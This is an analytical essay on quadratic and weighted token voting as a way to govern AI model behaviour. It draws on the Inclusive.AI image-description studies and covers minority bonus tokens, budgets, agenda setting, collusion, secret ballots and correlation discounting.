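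The organizer also has to check who qualifies. The image study relied on a screening survey, which may be enough when people gain little by lying. Extra tokens would give people a reason to lie and more reason to open several accounts. Asking for proof of disability would prevent some false claims, but it would force people to disclose private information to get their full share of tokens. In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues suggest keeping demographic details off the blockchain, which would hide them from the public but not from the person checking eligibility.

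The right number of extra tokens depends on the counting rule. Take the earlier example of 60 sighted users who oppose face descriptions and 40 blind users who want them. Each sighted user has one token, each blind user has b tokens, and everyone spends everything on one side. The blind users win if:

Weighted voting: 40 × b > 60, so b must be more than 1.5

Quadratic voting: 40 × √b > 60, so b must be more than 2.25

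With 10 blind users and 90 sighted ones, b would have to be more than 9 under weighted voting and more than 81 under quadratic voting. The square root shrinks an affected minority's advantage just as it shrinks a whale's. Quadratic voting and extra tokens for a small group therefore partly cancel each other out, and an organizer who combines them needs to account for this when setting the number of tokens.

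Above these thresholds, a united group can decide the matter alone. With a smaller bonus, it would still need allies. If each blind user in the 60/40 example had 1.25 tokens under weighted voting, they would start with 50 votes against 60 and need to persuade six sighted users, compared with 11 if everyone had one token. A bonus of this size seems easier to defend than one that guarantees victory, because the blind users would still have to persuade people outside their group.

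The organizer could instead try to match each person's votes to their stake in the outcome. If face descriptions matter five times as much to a blind user as to a sighted one, the blind user should get 5 tokens for the sighted user's 1 under weighted voting, or 25 under quadratic voting. But the organizer would have to know this ratio in advance, and one purpose of voting with tokens is to find out how much people care. A fixed bonus for blind users would also give as much to someone who never uses the feature as to someone who depends on it every day, and nothing to a sighted person who cares for a blind parent.

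Even a well-chosen bonus conflicts with political equality, the idea that each member of a community should have the same say in its decisions. One person, one vote is an equal rule that everyone can understand and check. If a company gives blind users extra tokens, paying customers or technical experts could argue that they too have a special stake and deserve more. Some DAO members interviewed for the 2023 study wanted voting power to depend on how much each person had contributed, which could leave out people who are badly affected but have little time to take part.

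Supporters of extra tokens can reply that equality means giving equal weight to people's interests, and that equal votes do this only when people have similar amounts at stake. Few people think it unfair that only a town's residents vote on its local park. The second round of the image study went further than giving some voters extra tokens, since it admitted only blind voters.

This reply is convincing when a decision mostly affects one group. Describing faces comes close to such a decision, although the people in the photographs have an interest in their privacy and may not use the app. The reply is much less convincing for the political video study, where the vote concerned how a model should describe a presidential debate to everybody. Republicans were outnumbered, but giving them extra tokens for that reason would look to most people like rigging the vote.

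## Setting the budget so that strong preferences can count

When everyone gets the same number of tokens, a strongly affected minority may still gain influence by spending more of its tokens on the decision that matters to it. This works only if other voters want to spend their tokens on other decisions. Whether they do depends on how many decisions share one budget and what those decisions are.

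### What a fixed budget hides

As shown earlier, a voter's best quadratic ballot gives each item votes in proportion to its value. With B tokens and values of u₁, u₂ and so on, the first item should get this many votes:

v₁ = √B × u₁ / √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The expression after the division sign is the Euclidean length of the voter's values, the square root of the sum of their squares. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) reach the same formula for a budget of one divisible token. The formula assumes that every extra vote helps equally, which is not strictly true, but they suggest that voters may not notice the difference.

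Doubling all of a voter's values also doubles the length of the value vector, so the votes stay the same. The ballot therefore shows how much a voter cares about one item compared with the others, but not how much the voter cares overall. If an option is worth 10 to one person and 1 to another, and neither cares about anything else on the ballot, both put all B tokens on it and get √B votes.

The same applied to the Inclusive.AI participants, who could use their tokens on only one ballot. A bigger budget would not have helped, because if tokens are divisible, giving everyone four times as many doubles every quadratic total and leaves the winner unchanged.

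In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) give the first formal definition of quadratic voting with a fixed budget and several options. Voters cast whole numbers of votes for or against each option, and the squares of those numbers must not add up to more than the budget. They also prove a seemingly more hopeful result, that this system is "safe from the tyranny of the majority", meaning that an option can lose even if at least half the voters rank it first.

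The proof is an example with three voters. Two cast one vote each for the first option, and the third casts three votes for the second, which wins 3 to 2. But casting three votes takes nine tokens, so each majority voter left at least eight unspent. Either could have reversed the result by casting three votes. When a ballot has only two options and everybody spends the whole budget on their favorite, the majority always wins.

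With four options, a smaller group can win if the majority splits its votes, no matter how strongly the smaller group feels. Suppose 60 voters like three of the options equally and 40 like only the fourth. With 16 tokens each, the 60 give each of their options about 139 quadratic votes, and the 40 give theirs 160. The 40 would still win if they hardly cared, and they would also win under one person, one vote if the 60 divided evenly.

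### How many issues a minority needs

Now suppose the ballot has several yes-or-no issues, and each of 100 voters divides a budget of 16 tokens among them. Twenty voters care only about issue A. The other 80 oppose them on A but care equally about k issues, including A, and spread their tokens evenly among those k issues.

If A is the only issue, everyone spends 16 tokens on it and gets 4 votes under quadratic voting. The minority loses 320 to 80. With k issues, each majority voter has only 16/k tokens for A, so the minority wins if:

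Quadratic voting: 20 × √16 > 80 × √(16/k), which means 80 > 320/√k, or k > 16

Weighted voting: 20 × 16 > 80 × 16/k, which means 320 > 1,280/k, or k > 4

One person, one vote: 20 > 80, which is never true

The minority therefore needs at least 17 issues under quadratic voting and 5 under weighted voting. The number of tokens cancels out of both calculations. (It matters a little in practice, since nobody can divide 16 whole tokens among 17 issues.)

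For groups of other sizes, k must exceed the ratio of majority to minority under weighted voting, and the square of that ratio under quadratic voting.

| Minority among 100 voters | Fewest issues, weighted voting | Fewest issues, quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 82 |

With equal budgets and sincere voters, weighted voting favors a concentrated minority more than quadratic voting does, because quadratic voting counts only the square root of the tokens a voter puts on an issue. A voter who puts 16 tokens on A gets 4 votes, while one who puts a single token on each of 16 issues gets 16 votes in total.

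Weighted voting closely resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter has several votes to spread among candidates or concentrate on one. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, note that US courts have recommended cumulative voting to remedy unfair representation in local elections.

It is less clear which threshold is right. If every voter's values add up to the same total, each minority voter has k times as much at stake on A as each majority voter, so the minority as a whole has more at stake when 20 × k > 80, or k > 4, which is the weighted threshold. If every voter's values have the same Euclidean length instead, a minority voter has only √k times as much at stake, and the threshold is 16. Casella and Sanchez show that quadratic voting with a fixed budget gives the best overall result in the second case.

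Both cases assume that people have comparable amounts at stake overall, but a strongly affected minority may have more. If A matters ten times as much to each minority voter as to each majority voter, the minority has 200 units at stake against 80. It ought to win even if A is the only issue, but under quadratic voting it would win only if there were at least 17 issues.

### When voters pile their tokens onto one issue

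The advantage of weighted voting depends on the majority spreading its tokens across issues, but strategic voters would put all their tokens on the issue they care about most. In a similar system, people cast one regular vote on each issue and distribute some bonus votes. Casella and Sanchez cite a proof that the best strategy in that system is to put all the bonus votes on one issue when the electorate is large and preferences are independent.

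Suppose the 80 majority voters care 10% more about A than about each other issue. If they vote strategically under weighted voting, each puts all 16 tokens on A. With five issues, the minority's 320 to 256 victory becomes a 1,280 to 320 defeat, and adding more issues doesn't help the minority. Under quadratic voting, the same 10% difference leads majority voters to spend only slightly more on A, so the minority needs 20 issues to win instead of 17.

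Majority voters may have different favorites. If these are spread evenly over the k issues, 80/k voters put 16 tokens each on A, and the total is the same as if all 80 had spread their tokens evenly. Under strategic weighted voting, the result depends on whether more than 20 of the 80 put A first. Someone who cares slightly more about A than about anything else counts as much as someone who cares only about A, which defeats the purpose of measuring preference intensity.

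Quadratic voting reduces this problem if people respond to the incentive. Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified version with Californians recruited online in 2016. About half of the 647 participants could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2 across four ballot propositions. These weights are roughly what voters would get by splitting four tokens equally among their votes, since the exact square roots would be 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. Voters did not have to calculate anything.

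In theory, 24% of participants should have cast the single heavy vote, given the priorities they had reported beforehand, but 40% did. In the 100-voter example, such behavior could help or hurt the minority. If 40% of the majority each put everything on one issue, with their choices spread evenly, the minority would need only 9 issues under quadratic voting. If all 32 of these voters chose A, they alone would cast 128 votes against the minority's 80.

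Casella and Sanchez found that their quadratic ballot performed better when they added a regular vote on each issue, which moves the result closer to majority rule. This offsets people's tendency to concentrate their votes too much, but it makes it harder for small groups to win. If each of the 100 voters also had one regular vote per issue, the minority would have 20 × (1 + 4) = 100 votes on A, and the majority would have 80 + 320/√k. The minority would then win A only if the ballot had at least 257 issues.

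### Who sets the agenda

Even 17 issues may be too many for people to consider carefully, since participants in the image study spent about an hour on a single issue. An organizer who wants informed votes might therefore prefer a handful, which would be enough for a minority of 40% but not for one of 20%.

The number of issues is also a crude measure, because their importance to the majority matters too. Adding trivial issues makes no difference, since the majority would not spend tokens on them, but a single important one can be enough to let a minority win on another issue. Suppose an app's users vote on face descriptions and on whether the company may keep their photographs, and the 80 sighted users care four times as much about the photographs. Under quadratic voting with 16 tokens per person, each sighted user spends about 15 tokens on the photographs and about one on faces. If the 20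 blind users care only about faces, they cast four votes each and win that issue by 80 votes to 78.

A company that controls the agenda could therefore decide the result without changing the tokens or the counting rule. It could make the blind users lose by holding a separate vote on face descriptions with a fresh budget, or by adding a second proposal that threatens them and forces them to divide their tokens. *Plurality* makes the more general point that voting only settles questions that people have already posed through other social processes.

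One solution is to let voters propose issues, as Sharma and colleagues suggest for future versions of their platform. According to *Plurality*, players of *Civilization VI* can spend the same points on nominating special issues as on voting. An AI platform could do the same with tokens, which would discourage frivolous proposals. But a small group that spent tokens to get its issue on the ballot would have fewer left to win the vote. Requiring signatures instead would avoid this problem, provided a small group could collect enough of them.

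The list of options within an issue can also change the result. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an existing option cannot change the winner, as long as the copy does not win. Their proof assumes that voters give the copy as many votes as the original and leave the rest of their ballots alone. People who have spent their whole budget can't do that.

Suppose 55 voters support one option, 45 support another, and each voter has 16 tokens. Under quadratic voting, the first option wins 220 to 180. If someone adds a near-copy of the first option and its supporters split their tokens evenly between the two versions, each version gets only about 156 votes and the other option wins. A careful voter would put all their tokens on one version, but the 55 would still have to choose the same one.

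Georgescu and colleagues' definition also allows negative votes, which use as many tokens as positive ones. Four votes for one option, three against a second and one for a third use 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 tokens. Someone with 16 tokens might want to stop one of four options and be indifferent among the other three. Without negative votes, as in the Inclusive.AI experiments, they could divide their tokens equally among those three, which would put the option they oppose about 2.3 votes behind each. With negative votes, they could spend 12 tokens against it and divide the other 4 equally among the rest, which would put it about 4.6 votes behind each.

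This would help a minority that mainly wants to prevent one particular change. It would also help a majority vote down a minority's favorite, even if the majority cannot agree on an alternative, so it is unclear whether minorities would gain overall.

Organizers could test a planned ballot on simulated voters before using it. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a computer can check efficiently whether any voter would do better by voting differently, given everyone's preferences and votes. This check would reveal some incentives to vote strategically, though real preferences might differ from the simulated ones.

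### Saving tokens for later votes

A budget can also cover decisions made at different times. Casella and colleagues studied "storable votes", which people can save or spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions. They were particularly interested in groups that would lose every decision under majority rule.

They imagine 55 people who favor three proposals and 45 who oppose them. The proposals are worth 3, 2 and 1 to each supporter, while blocking them is worth 1, 2 and 3 to each opponent. All three pass under majority rule. If everybody had six votes and divided them in these proportions, the first proposal would pass by 165 to 45 and the second by 110 to 90, but the third would fail by 135 to 55. This is also the best result overall, because the opponents together have more at stake in the third proposal than the supporters do. Quadratic voting would produce the same winners.

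The minority wins the third proposal because the two groups have different priorities. If everyone used the same number of votes on each proposal, the result would be ordinary majority rule. Casella and colleagues prove that with enough bonus votes, there is always at least one equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, in which the minority sometimes wins. They guarantee this for every equilibrium only when there are more decisions than people in the majority, so 80 majority voters would require at least 81 decisions.

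In a smaller case with two decisions, each person has one regular vote per decision and two bonus votes to divide between the decisions. If group members' priorities vary independently, there is an equilibrium in which a minority of less than a quarter of the voters never wins. If everyone within a group has the same priorities, a minority needs at least 40% of the voters, and even then it wins one of the two decisions only a quarter of the time. The minority needs more voters in this second situation because the majority can act as a bloc.

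Saving also requires some confidence in the company. A voter who doesn't know whether it will hold another vote, or what that vote will be about, has good reason to spend everything now. A published schedule of votes would help, especially if the company could not drop an issue after people had saved for it.

Letting voters save tokens would make them unequal over time. The blog Technically Exists (2020) gives the example of one voter with ten credits and another with nine. The first can cast three votes for one candidate and one for another, but the second has too few credits to do the same. The gap could become much larger on a long-running platform. Someone who received 16 tokens per ballot and sat out the first 15 ballots would have 256 tokens for the next, enough for 16 votes on one issue, compared with 4 for a newcomer.

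An organizer could limit the damage by capping balances or letting old tokens expire. But the largest balances might belong to blind users who had waited years for a vote on face descriptions, and a cap would take away the influence they had saved. A cap of several budgets seems a reasonable compromise, since it would allow some saving without letting a few long-standing members dominate.

### Money or artificial tokens

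If people bought votes with money, as in the version of quadratic voting that Lalley and Weyl first proposed, they could always spend that money on something else. Their ballots would then reflect how much they care about the issues overall, as well as which issues they put first.

Georgescu and colleagues give an example with two voters and two options, X and Y. The first voter values X at 40 and Y at 30. The second values X at 0 and Y at 400, and casts five votes for Y and five against X. The first voter would have to pay at least $50 for a tie that would improve their expected outcome by only $5, so they abstain and Y wins. If each voter instead has 50 tokens with no other use, the first voter casts five votes for X and five against Y, and the result is a tie even though the second voter has 40 times as much at stake.

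In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study quadratic voting with money, for several alternatives and people with limited wealth. Each person pays the others the square of the support or opposition he or she expresses. Georgescu and colleagues, citing earlier work by the same group, report that outcomes approach the best possible as the number of voters grows, while each person's payment shrinks. They infer that in very large groups even a small budget of tokens would be enough, and that the results for money would carry over to tokens.

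This inference is doubtful. In the money version, people make small payments because they would rather keep their money. In the fixed-budget model of Georgescu and colleagues, voters gain nothing by keeping tokens, so they have no reason to spend less when they care less, however large the electorate is.

The square root in quadratic voting does not cancel out differences in wealth. If a dollar matters a hundredth as much to a rich voter as to a poor one, and both care equally about the outcome, the rich voter will buy 100 times as many votes. The poor voter gets an equal share of the money collected but may still lose a feature they depend on. Posner and Weyl nevertheless argue that quadratic voting should improve equity.

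In *Quadratic Election Law* (2016), Posner and Stephanopoulos examined the legal barriers to quadratic voting in the United States and proposed modified versions that might overcome them. In the version Georgescu and colleagues describe, every voter gets the same number of credits to divide among several yes-or-no votes. This removes the direct influence of wealth, as long as voters cannot sell their credits, but it also removes information about how much each voter cares overall.

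The rising cost of each additional vote can also be a drawback when voters disagree because some know more than others. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and blockchains, reports a result by Benhaim and colleagues about votes in which everyone wants the same thing but some people have better information about a proposal's quality. The rising cost can push better-informed voters toward abstaining, so that quadratic voting does worse than a rule where each vote costs the same. Deciding how to make a description of a presidential debate more accurate is partly a problem of this kind.

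For a vote on AI behavior, equal tokens seem preferable to money. A company that charged its users for influence over a model would struggle to convince them the process was democratic, and disabled users with low incomes could lose most of their say. But spending tokens shows less than spending money about how strongly voters care, so the organizer would have to compensate by putting several important issues under the same budget.

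### A group with a stake in every issue

Sharing a budget stops helping when the minority has too many issues of its own. Suppose the 20 minority voters care equally about j of the k issues and divide their tokens among them, while the 80 others still spread theirs over all k. The minority wins its issues if:

Quadratic voting: 20 × √(16/j) > 80 × √(16/k), or k > 16 × j

Weighted voting: 20 × 16/j > 80 × 16/k, or k > 4 × j

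A minority with two issues of its own needs a ballot of at least 33 issues under quadratic voting, or 9 under weighted voting, to win them. If every issue on the ballot hurts the minority equally, j equals k and neither condition can hold. The minority then loses each issue 4 to 1, the ratio of the two groups' sizes, however badly the decisions affect it. A fixed budget gives such a group no advantage over one person, one vote unless its members agree to concentrate on one issue and give up the others.

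Blind users could easily be in this position on a ballot about how an AI model describes pictures. They might depend on its descriptions of faces, charts, street signs and medicine labels, while sighted users could manage without them. Saving tokens would not help if later ballots were similar. The organizer could give blind users extra tokens, with the difficulties that involves, or guarantee certain features outside the vote. Posner and Weyl are skeptical of legal guarantees, arguing that protected rights and supermajority rules can cause problems such as gridlock. But with equal budgets, blind users cannot show that they have more at stake on every issue than everyone else.

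## Limiting collusion and vote trading

Even when everyone has the same budget, voters can gain influence by agreeing on how to spend their tokens. Such collusion can be a private trade between two people or an open campaign by a large group. Quadratic voting makes it unusually rewarding because a voter's first tokens on an issue buy more votes than later ones. A group therefore gets the most votes from its tokens when many people each spend a little. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, an early blog post, the economist Robin Hanson worried more about collusion than about agenda-setting or vote-buying.

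### Why square roots reward a trade

Suppose two voters have 16 tokens each. One cares only about face descriptions and the other only about how long the company keeps photographs. Acting alone, each spends everything on his or her own issue and gives it 4 votes. If they agree to put 8 tokens on each issue, each issue gets:

√8 + √8 ≈ 5.66 votes

Both voters gain 41% more voting power without spending an extra token. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that an even split is the best deal for a pair and multiplies each voter's power by √2. They studied Optimism, a blockchain project that once used quadratic voting to decide how to reward useful software. The deal would be pointless under weighted voting, since each issue would get 16 votes either way.

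Larger groups gain more. If g voters each have a different issue and everyone divides 16 tokens equally among the g issues, each issue gets:

g × √(16/g) = 4 × √g

Four people can double their votes this way, and sixteen can quadruple them.

The same algebra rewards a single person who spreads tokens over several accounts. If tokens can move between accounts, someone with 16 of them can put one in each of 16 accounts and cast 16 votes instead of 4, which undoes the square root completely. Weighted voting offers no such gain, because 16 tokens are worth 16 votes wherever they sit. (Opening extra accounts that each receive a fresh budget is a different fraud, and it works under both rules.)

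Georgescu and colleagues describe vote trading as a way to save tokens. If one voter casts 4 votes on one issue and none on a second, and another voter does the reverse, each uses 16 tokens. If each moves one vote to the other's issue, both totals stay at 4, but each voter uses only 9 + 1 = 10 tokens. They expect almost any real electorate to contain people who could save tokens this way, because voters' priorities never match perfectly. Where ballots allow negative votes, even opponents can trade. If one voter has cast 4 votes for an option and another has cast 4 against it, both can withdraw their votes without changing the result, which frees 16 tokens each for other issues.

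The weakness of these deals is that each side gains by cheating. If the two voters in the first example promise to split their tokens evenly, this is how many votes one of them can expect for his or her own issue:

| | Partner keeps the promise | Partner breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter keeps the promise | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| Voter breaks it | 6.83 | 4 |

A voter who agrees to trade votes does better by breaking the promise, whatever the partner does, even though both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The deal is therefore likely to hold only if the two can check on each other or expect to trade again. So Yu and colleagues see more risk where the same people vote in every round, and recommend regularly replacing some of them.

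A vote-trading deal between two people fails if one defects, but a larger group's deal can still benefit the members who keep their promise. If only m of the g members do so, each of those m gets 4 × m/√g votes for his or her issue, which is more than 4 as long as m is greater than √g. In a group of 100, the members who keep their promise gain if there are at least eleven of them. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) reports a similar result for quadratic funding, a method for dividing a pot of money among projects.

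### Majorities can coordinate too

In the earlier example of 100 voters with 16 tokens each, 20 people who cared only about issue A could beat 80 opponents who spread their tokens over at least 17 issues. The 20 cast 80 votes on A. The other 80 would tie by spending one token each on A and win by spending slightly more.

They give up very little by doing this. Someone who spends one token on A has 15 left, which buy 97% as many votes on other issues as 16 would. Even that loss may not matter. If the 80 agree with one another on the other issues, they'll probably win those anyway. If they disagree, both sides of each issue lose the same share of their votes, so the balance between them stays the same.

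Adding issues to the ballot doesn't make coordination harder. With 64 issues, the 80 majority voters would each spend only a quarter of a token on A without coordinating, and the minority would win by 80 votes to 40. But the majority would still need only slightly more than one token each to reverse the result. Someone would have to notice the problem and post a message telling everyone to put two tokens on A. If all 80 complied, they would win by 113 votes to 80, and they would still win if 23 ignored the message.

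Weighted voting protects the minority better here. The 20 minority members would have 320 votes on A, so each of the 80 others would have to spend more than 4 tokens, a quarter of the budget, to outvote them, and some might decide that A isn't worth it.

Voters can coordinate without secret deals. Asking supporters to turn out for an issue is ordinary politics, and a platform's discussion forum is an obvious place to start such a campaign. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021), a paper on collective choice, concludes that collusion in voting appears impossible to avoid and compares it to forming a political party.

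Minorities can form parties as well. Suppose the 100 voters include 20 blind users who care only about face descriptions and 20 deaf users who care only about captions. The other 60 oppose both features and spread their tokens evenly over k issues. If the two minorities act separately, each casts 80 votes on its own issue and wins only if the ballot has at least 10 issues. If all 40 people put 8 tokens on each feature, each feature gets 113 votes, and both win with as few as 5 issues on the ballot.

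There seems to be little reason to forbid vote trading. In *Quadratic Voting and Collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that helping others in return for their help is basic to civilization, so a rule that encourages it deserves credit. Another distinguishes secret or illegal schemes from open coalitions, such as the one between the Teamsters, an American labor union, and the civil rights movement.

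One objection to quadratic voting is that it rewards coalitions whether or not they help the people with most at stake. Well-connected voters can gain at the expense of equally affected people who don't know one another. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) calls collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding because deterring it conflicts with building a community. The same conflict arises on a platform like Inclusive.AI, which has people discuss an issue and then relies on them to vote independently.

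### How large a colluding group has to be

Most research on collusion and vote trading under quadratic voting concerns the original version, where people buy votes with money. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) considers a yes-or-no vote and assumes the worst case, that the colluders are the people with the strongest feelings on one side. Normally, each of them would consider only their own benefit when buying votes. In a group of M people who act in their common interest, each member also counts the benefit to the others, so the group buys M times as many votes as its members would have bought separately.

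Weyl estimated that in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, a hidden group of only three to seven people could do serious damage. The number rises to nearly 100 if members are free to break the agreement. It rises again if other voters suspect collusion, because they then expect a closer result and buy more votes, so the colluders must buy more too. In that case, 100 colluders would cause a loss of about 0.5% of the possible benefit, compared with 0.058% without them, and roughly a thousand would be needed to make a significant difference.

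Weyl acknowledged that these calculations use approximations instead of full proofs, and put his confidence in the main claims at 90% or more. The results depend on how unequal people's stakes are. Georgescu and colleagues cite his work as showing that a coalition must be large relative to the electorate to do harm, but this holds only if members can defect or outsiders expect collusion. They add that small electorates are more vulnerable to collusion, because each person has a larger effect on the outcome and a determined voter needs to persuade or bribe fewer people.

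Weyl's numbers don't carry over to a vote with fixed budgets. In his model, people who agree can collude by spending more money. If they each have 16 tokens and only one issue to spend them on, they are already spending everything, so an agreement adds nothing. Fixed budgets therefore rule out the collusion he studied, but people with different priorities can still trade votes.

Yu and colleagues simulated this second kind in 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They had a pair of voters split their votes between their favorite projects. This barely changed the projects' shares of the money. The change was between 0.013 and 0.018 on a scale where 0 means no change and 100 means the squared changes add up to as much as the squared original shares. Quadratic voting was the most resistant of the three methods they compared, although they tested each method against a different attack.

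These results are more reassuring for dividing money among hundreds of projects than for choosing one of four options, where a small shift in votes can change the winner. In the Inclusive.AI experiments, two colluding participants would have made up between 7% and 11% of an experimental arm.

### What the Inclusive.AI team did about it

In their interim report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues write that it is "so hard to suppress a black market for vote trading" under quadratic voting, because people have an incentive to create one. They suggest having language models cast the votes on people's behalf, because the organizer can prevent the models from trading with one another.

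This would stop deals made during the vote, but people could still make them earlier. The two voters in the first example could each tell their model that they care equally about face descriptions and photographs. The models would then split the tokens 8 and 8 without communicating. A majority could coordinate in the same way. Models that inferred preferences from years of ordinary behavior would be harder to mislead, but they would need a lot of personal data. Voters would also have to trust whoever ran the simulation to represent them correctly.

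Neither experiment used simulated voters. The 2026 article on the image study omits the remark about vote trading, but Sharma and colleagues still mention training a language model on people's preferences and then aggregating the results.

The experiments did not measure collusion, and they gave participants little opportunity for it. Each person voted on only one question, so they had no vote on a second issue to trade. In the quadratic arms, someone who wanted the model to track preferences and someone who wanted tags could have agreed to split their tokens between those two options, raising both against the other two. But they had little incentive to do so, because participants received the same payment whatever the result and the vote was not binding. Some people in the image study may have known each other, since the team recruited partly through acquaintances, but random assignment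 would often have put them in different arms.

A permanent platform with real consequences would be very different from the experiments. In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues identify fake accounts and bots as a weakness and suggest biometric or physical ID checks. They also propose a rotating panel of randomly chosen voters so that no clique could keep control. This resembles the rotation that Yu and colleagues recommend, and should make long-running trades harder. Rotation would also prevent people from saving tokens for later votes, and a small random panel might include only one or two blind users.

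### Secret ballots and non-transferable tokens

The most familiar defense is the secret ballot. Voters have less reason to trade votes, and vote-buyers have less reason to pay, when they can't verify that the other person kept a promise. Hiding ballots from the public isn't enough, because voters might choose to reveal their own. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, who says that voters must be unable to prove to anyone else how they voted.

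Inclusive.AI's design makes collusion and vote trading harder to limit. Participants sign their votes with a wallet, and Sharma and colleagues present the transparency of the voting record as an advantage. The platform identifies people by pseudonyms, but a voter can usually prove that a wallet is theirs by signing another message with it. If outsiders can see how each wallet voted, someone selling their vote can prove to the buyer that they voted as agreed.

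The 2026 article mentions "confidential DAOs", which encrypt their data but keep a log that nobody can alter. Such a system could help if it also prevented voters from decrypting their own ballots for a buyer. Cryptographers have designed systems that come close to this, in which an operator can read the votes but can't falsify the count. Voters still have to trust the operator not to help with collusion. For a vote about an AI company's product, an independent organization would be a better operator than the company.

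Secrecy is much less effective against a majority whose members want the same thing. The 80 voters who oppose issue A don't need proof of how the others voted, since most of them can spare a token or two without worrying about betrayal. The blind and deaf users risk more. If the deaf users broke their promise, the blind users would have spent half their tokens on captions and got nothing in return. A secret ballot could therefore prevent a useful coalition of minorities without stopping the majority's campaign.

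Non-transferable tokens stop people from buying tokens or spreading them over several accounts, so an organizer who uses quadratic voting should require them. But people could still sell access to their accounts or promise to vote a certain way. The organizer must also make sure that each person has only one account.

Weyl estimated that, in quadratic voting with money, one person posing as one or two dozen voters could do significant harm in a California-sized vote if nobody suspected the fraud. If other voters anticipated it, doing such harm would take hundreds of thousands of false identities.

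### Discounting the votes of people who usually agree

Plural quadratic voting instead accepts that people will cooperate, and gives less weight to votes from people who are closely connected. *Plurality* calls the general idea "correlation discounting". In *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2022) developed it for both funding and voting. One of their techniques applies a discount to each pair of people.

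To see how this works, take two voters who spend t₁ and t₂ tokens on an issue. Their combined votes under ordinary quadratic voting are √t₁ + √t₂. The square of this is:

t₁ + t₂ + 2 × √(t₁ × t₂)

The first two terms are what a single person with all the tokens would have. The last term is a bonus for being two people. In its simplest form, a pairwise discount multiplies the bonus by a number k between 0 and 1, then takes the square root again:

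Votes = √(t₁ + t₂ + 2 × k × √(t₁ × t₂))

If the two voters have no connection, k is 1 and they get their ordinary quadratic votes. If they always act together, k is 0 and they count as one person. The two traders at the start of this section each put 8 tokens on both issues and together got 5.66 votes on each issue. With k at 0, they would get √16 = 4 votes on each, the same as without the deal. A larger group has one bonus term for every pair of members.

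The organizer has to estimate k from evidence such as how often two people have voted alike or which groups they belong to. *Plurality* acknowledges that this requires identity systems that record people's social connections. Voters might object to handing over such information, particularly if it included membership of a disability organization. They might also try to look independent by voting differently from each other on issues they don't care about.

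The more serious difficulty is that people can agree without colluding. Twenty blind users may all put their tokens on face descriptions because they have the same need, even if they have never met. A record of their votes could look just like that of 20 people following instructions. With 16 tokens each, this is how many votes they would have:

| How the count treats the 20 blind voters | Votes |
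|---|---|
| As independent (k = 1) | 80 |
| As partly connected (k = 0.5) | 58 |
| As one voter (k = 0) | 17.9 |

The last figure is the square root of the group's 320 tokens. The group would lose more than three quarters of its votes because its members agree.

Whether it would also lose the decision depends on how the discount treats everyone else. If the 80 sighted voters also counted as one voter, they would have to spend more than 4 tokens each on the issue to win, the same threshold as under weighted voting. Under ordinary quadratic voting, they need only one token each. A discount that treated both groups equally would therefore require the majority to spend more tokens to cancel the minority's votes.

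But sighted users are a large and varied group and will probably appear more independent. If k were just 0.05 for them and 0 for the blind users, one token from each sighted user would produce 19.9 votes and beat the minority's 17.9. An organizer could reduce this risk by setting a minimum value for k or by estimating k from votes on unrelated subjects, where blind users have no particular reason to agree. Either change would also make the discount less effective against real collusion.

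The Inclusive.AI team wanted to test plural quadratic voting. According to Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* (2023), a project page from a crowdfunding platform, they applied for money for a second phase on 22 November 2023. The four team members were Sharma, Yang Wang, the computer scientist Chris Kanich and Joel Miller, who had worked on the method with Weyl. They planned to find out whether decisions about AI improve when proposals with varied supporters get priority. They also wanted to recruit underserved people who already knew each other, to see how voters take their friends' and communities' interests into account. They intended to use cryptographic proofs to verify that each account belonged to a different person without revealing anything else about them.

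Gitcoin lists the application as approved but shows only $38.77 in crowdfunding for the project. No published Inclusive.AI experiment includes plural quadratic voting, and the 2026 article still describes identity checks as future work.

Miller has continued to develop the idea for crowdfunding. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich argue that ordinary quadratic funding caused problems on a real platform because it treated people as isolated and selfish, and they present a version that takes connections between people into account. Their earlier workshop paper, *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (2024), suggests using this approach for public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment. But crowdfunding can give some money to many projects, so a group whose votes are discounted may still get part of what it wants, whereas blind users who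 lose a vote on face descriptions get nothing.

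## Checking whether the voting rule changed the decision

A voting rule can change a decision in two ways. It can produce a different winner from the same ballots, as in the earlier example where Ada's option won the weighted count but not the quadratic one. It can also change how people vote, because people who know how their tokens will be counted may divide them differently.

In the abstract of their interim report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues write that the voting configurations in the image study "led to different winning outcomes". In their paper on the political video study, they write that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The published figures support neither claim well. The clearest effect is a shift in support for one option among participants from the Global South, but that option did not lead under any rule.

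### How people divided their tokens

The team calculated the percentage of each voter's tokens that went to each option, then averaged these percentages within each arm. Every voter therefore counts equally, even in the 20/80 arms. The highest average in each arm is in bold.

| Average share of tokens (%) | Quadratic, equal | Quadratic, 20/80 | Weighted, equal | Weighted, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
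| **Image study, round 1 (Global South)** | | | | |
| Keep current model | 16.3 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| Use additional user information | 16.0 | 14.9 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Track and apply user preferences | **32.2** | **33.6** | **32.0** | **30.1** |
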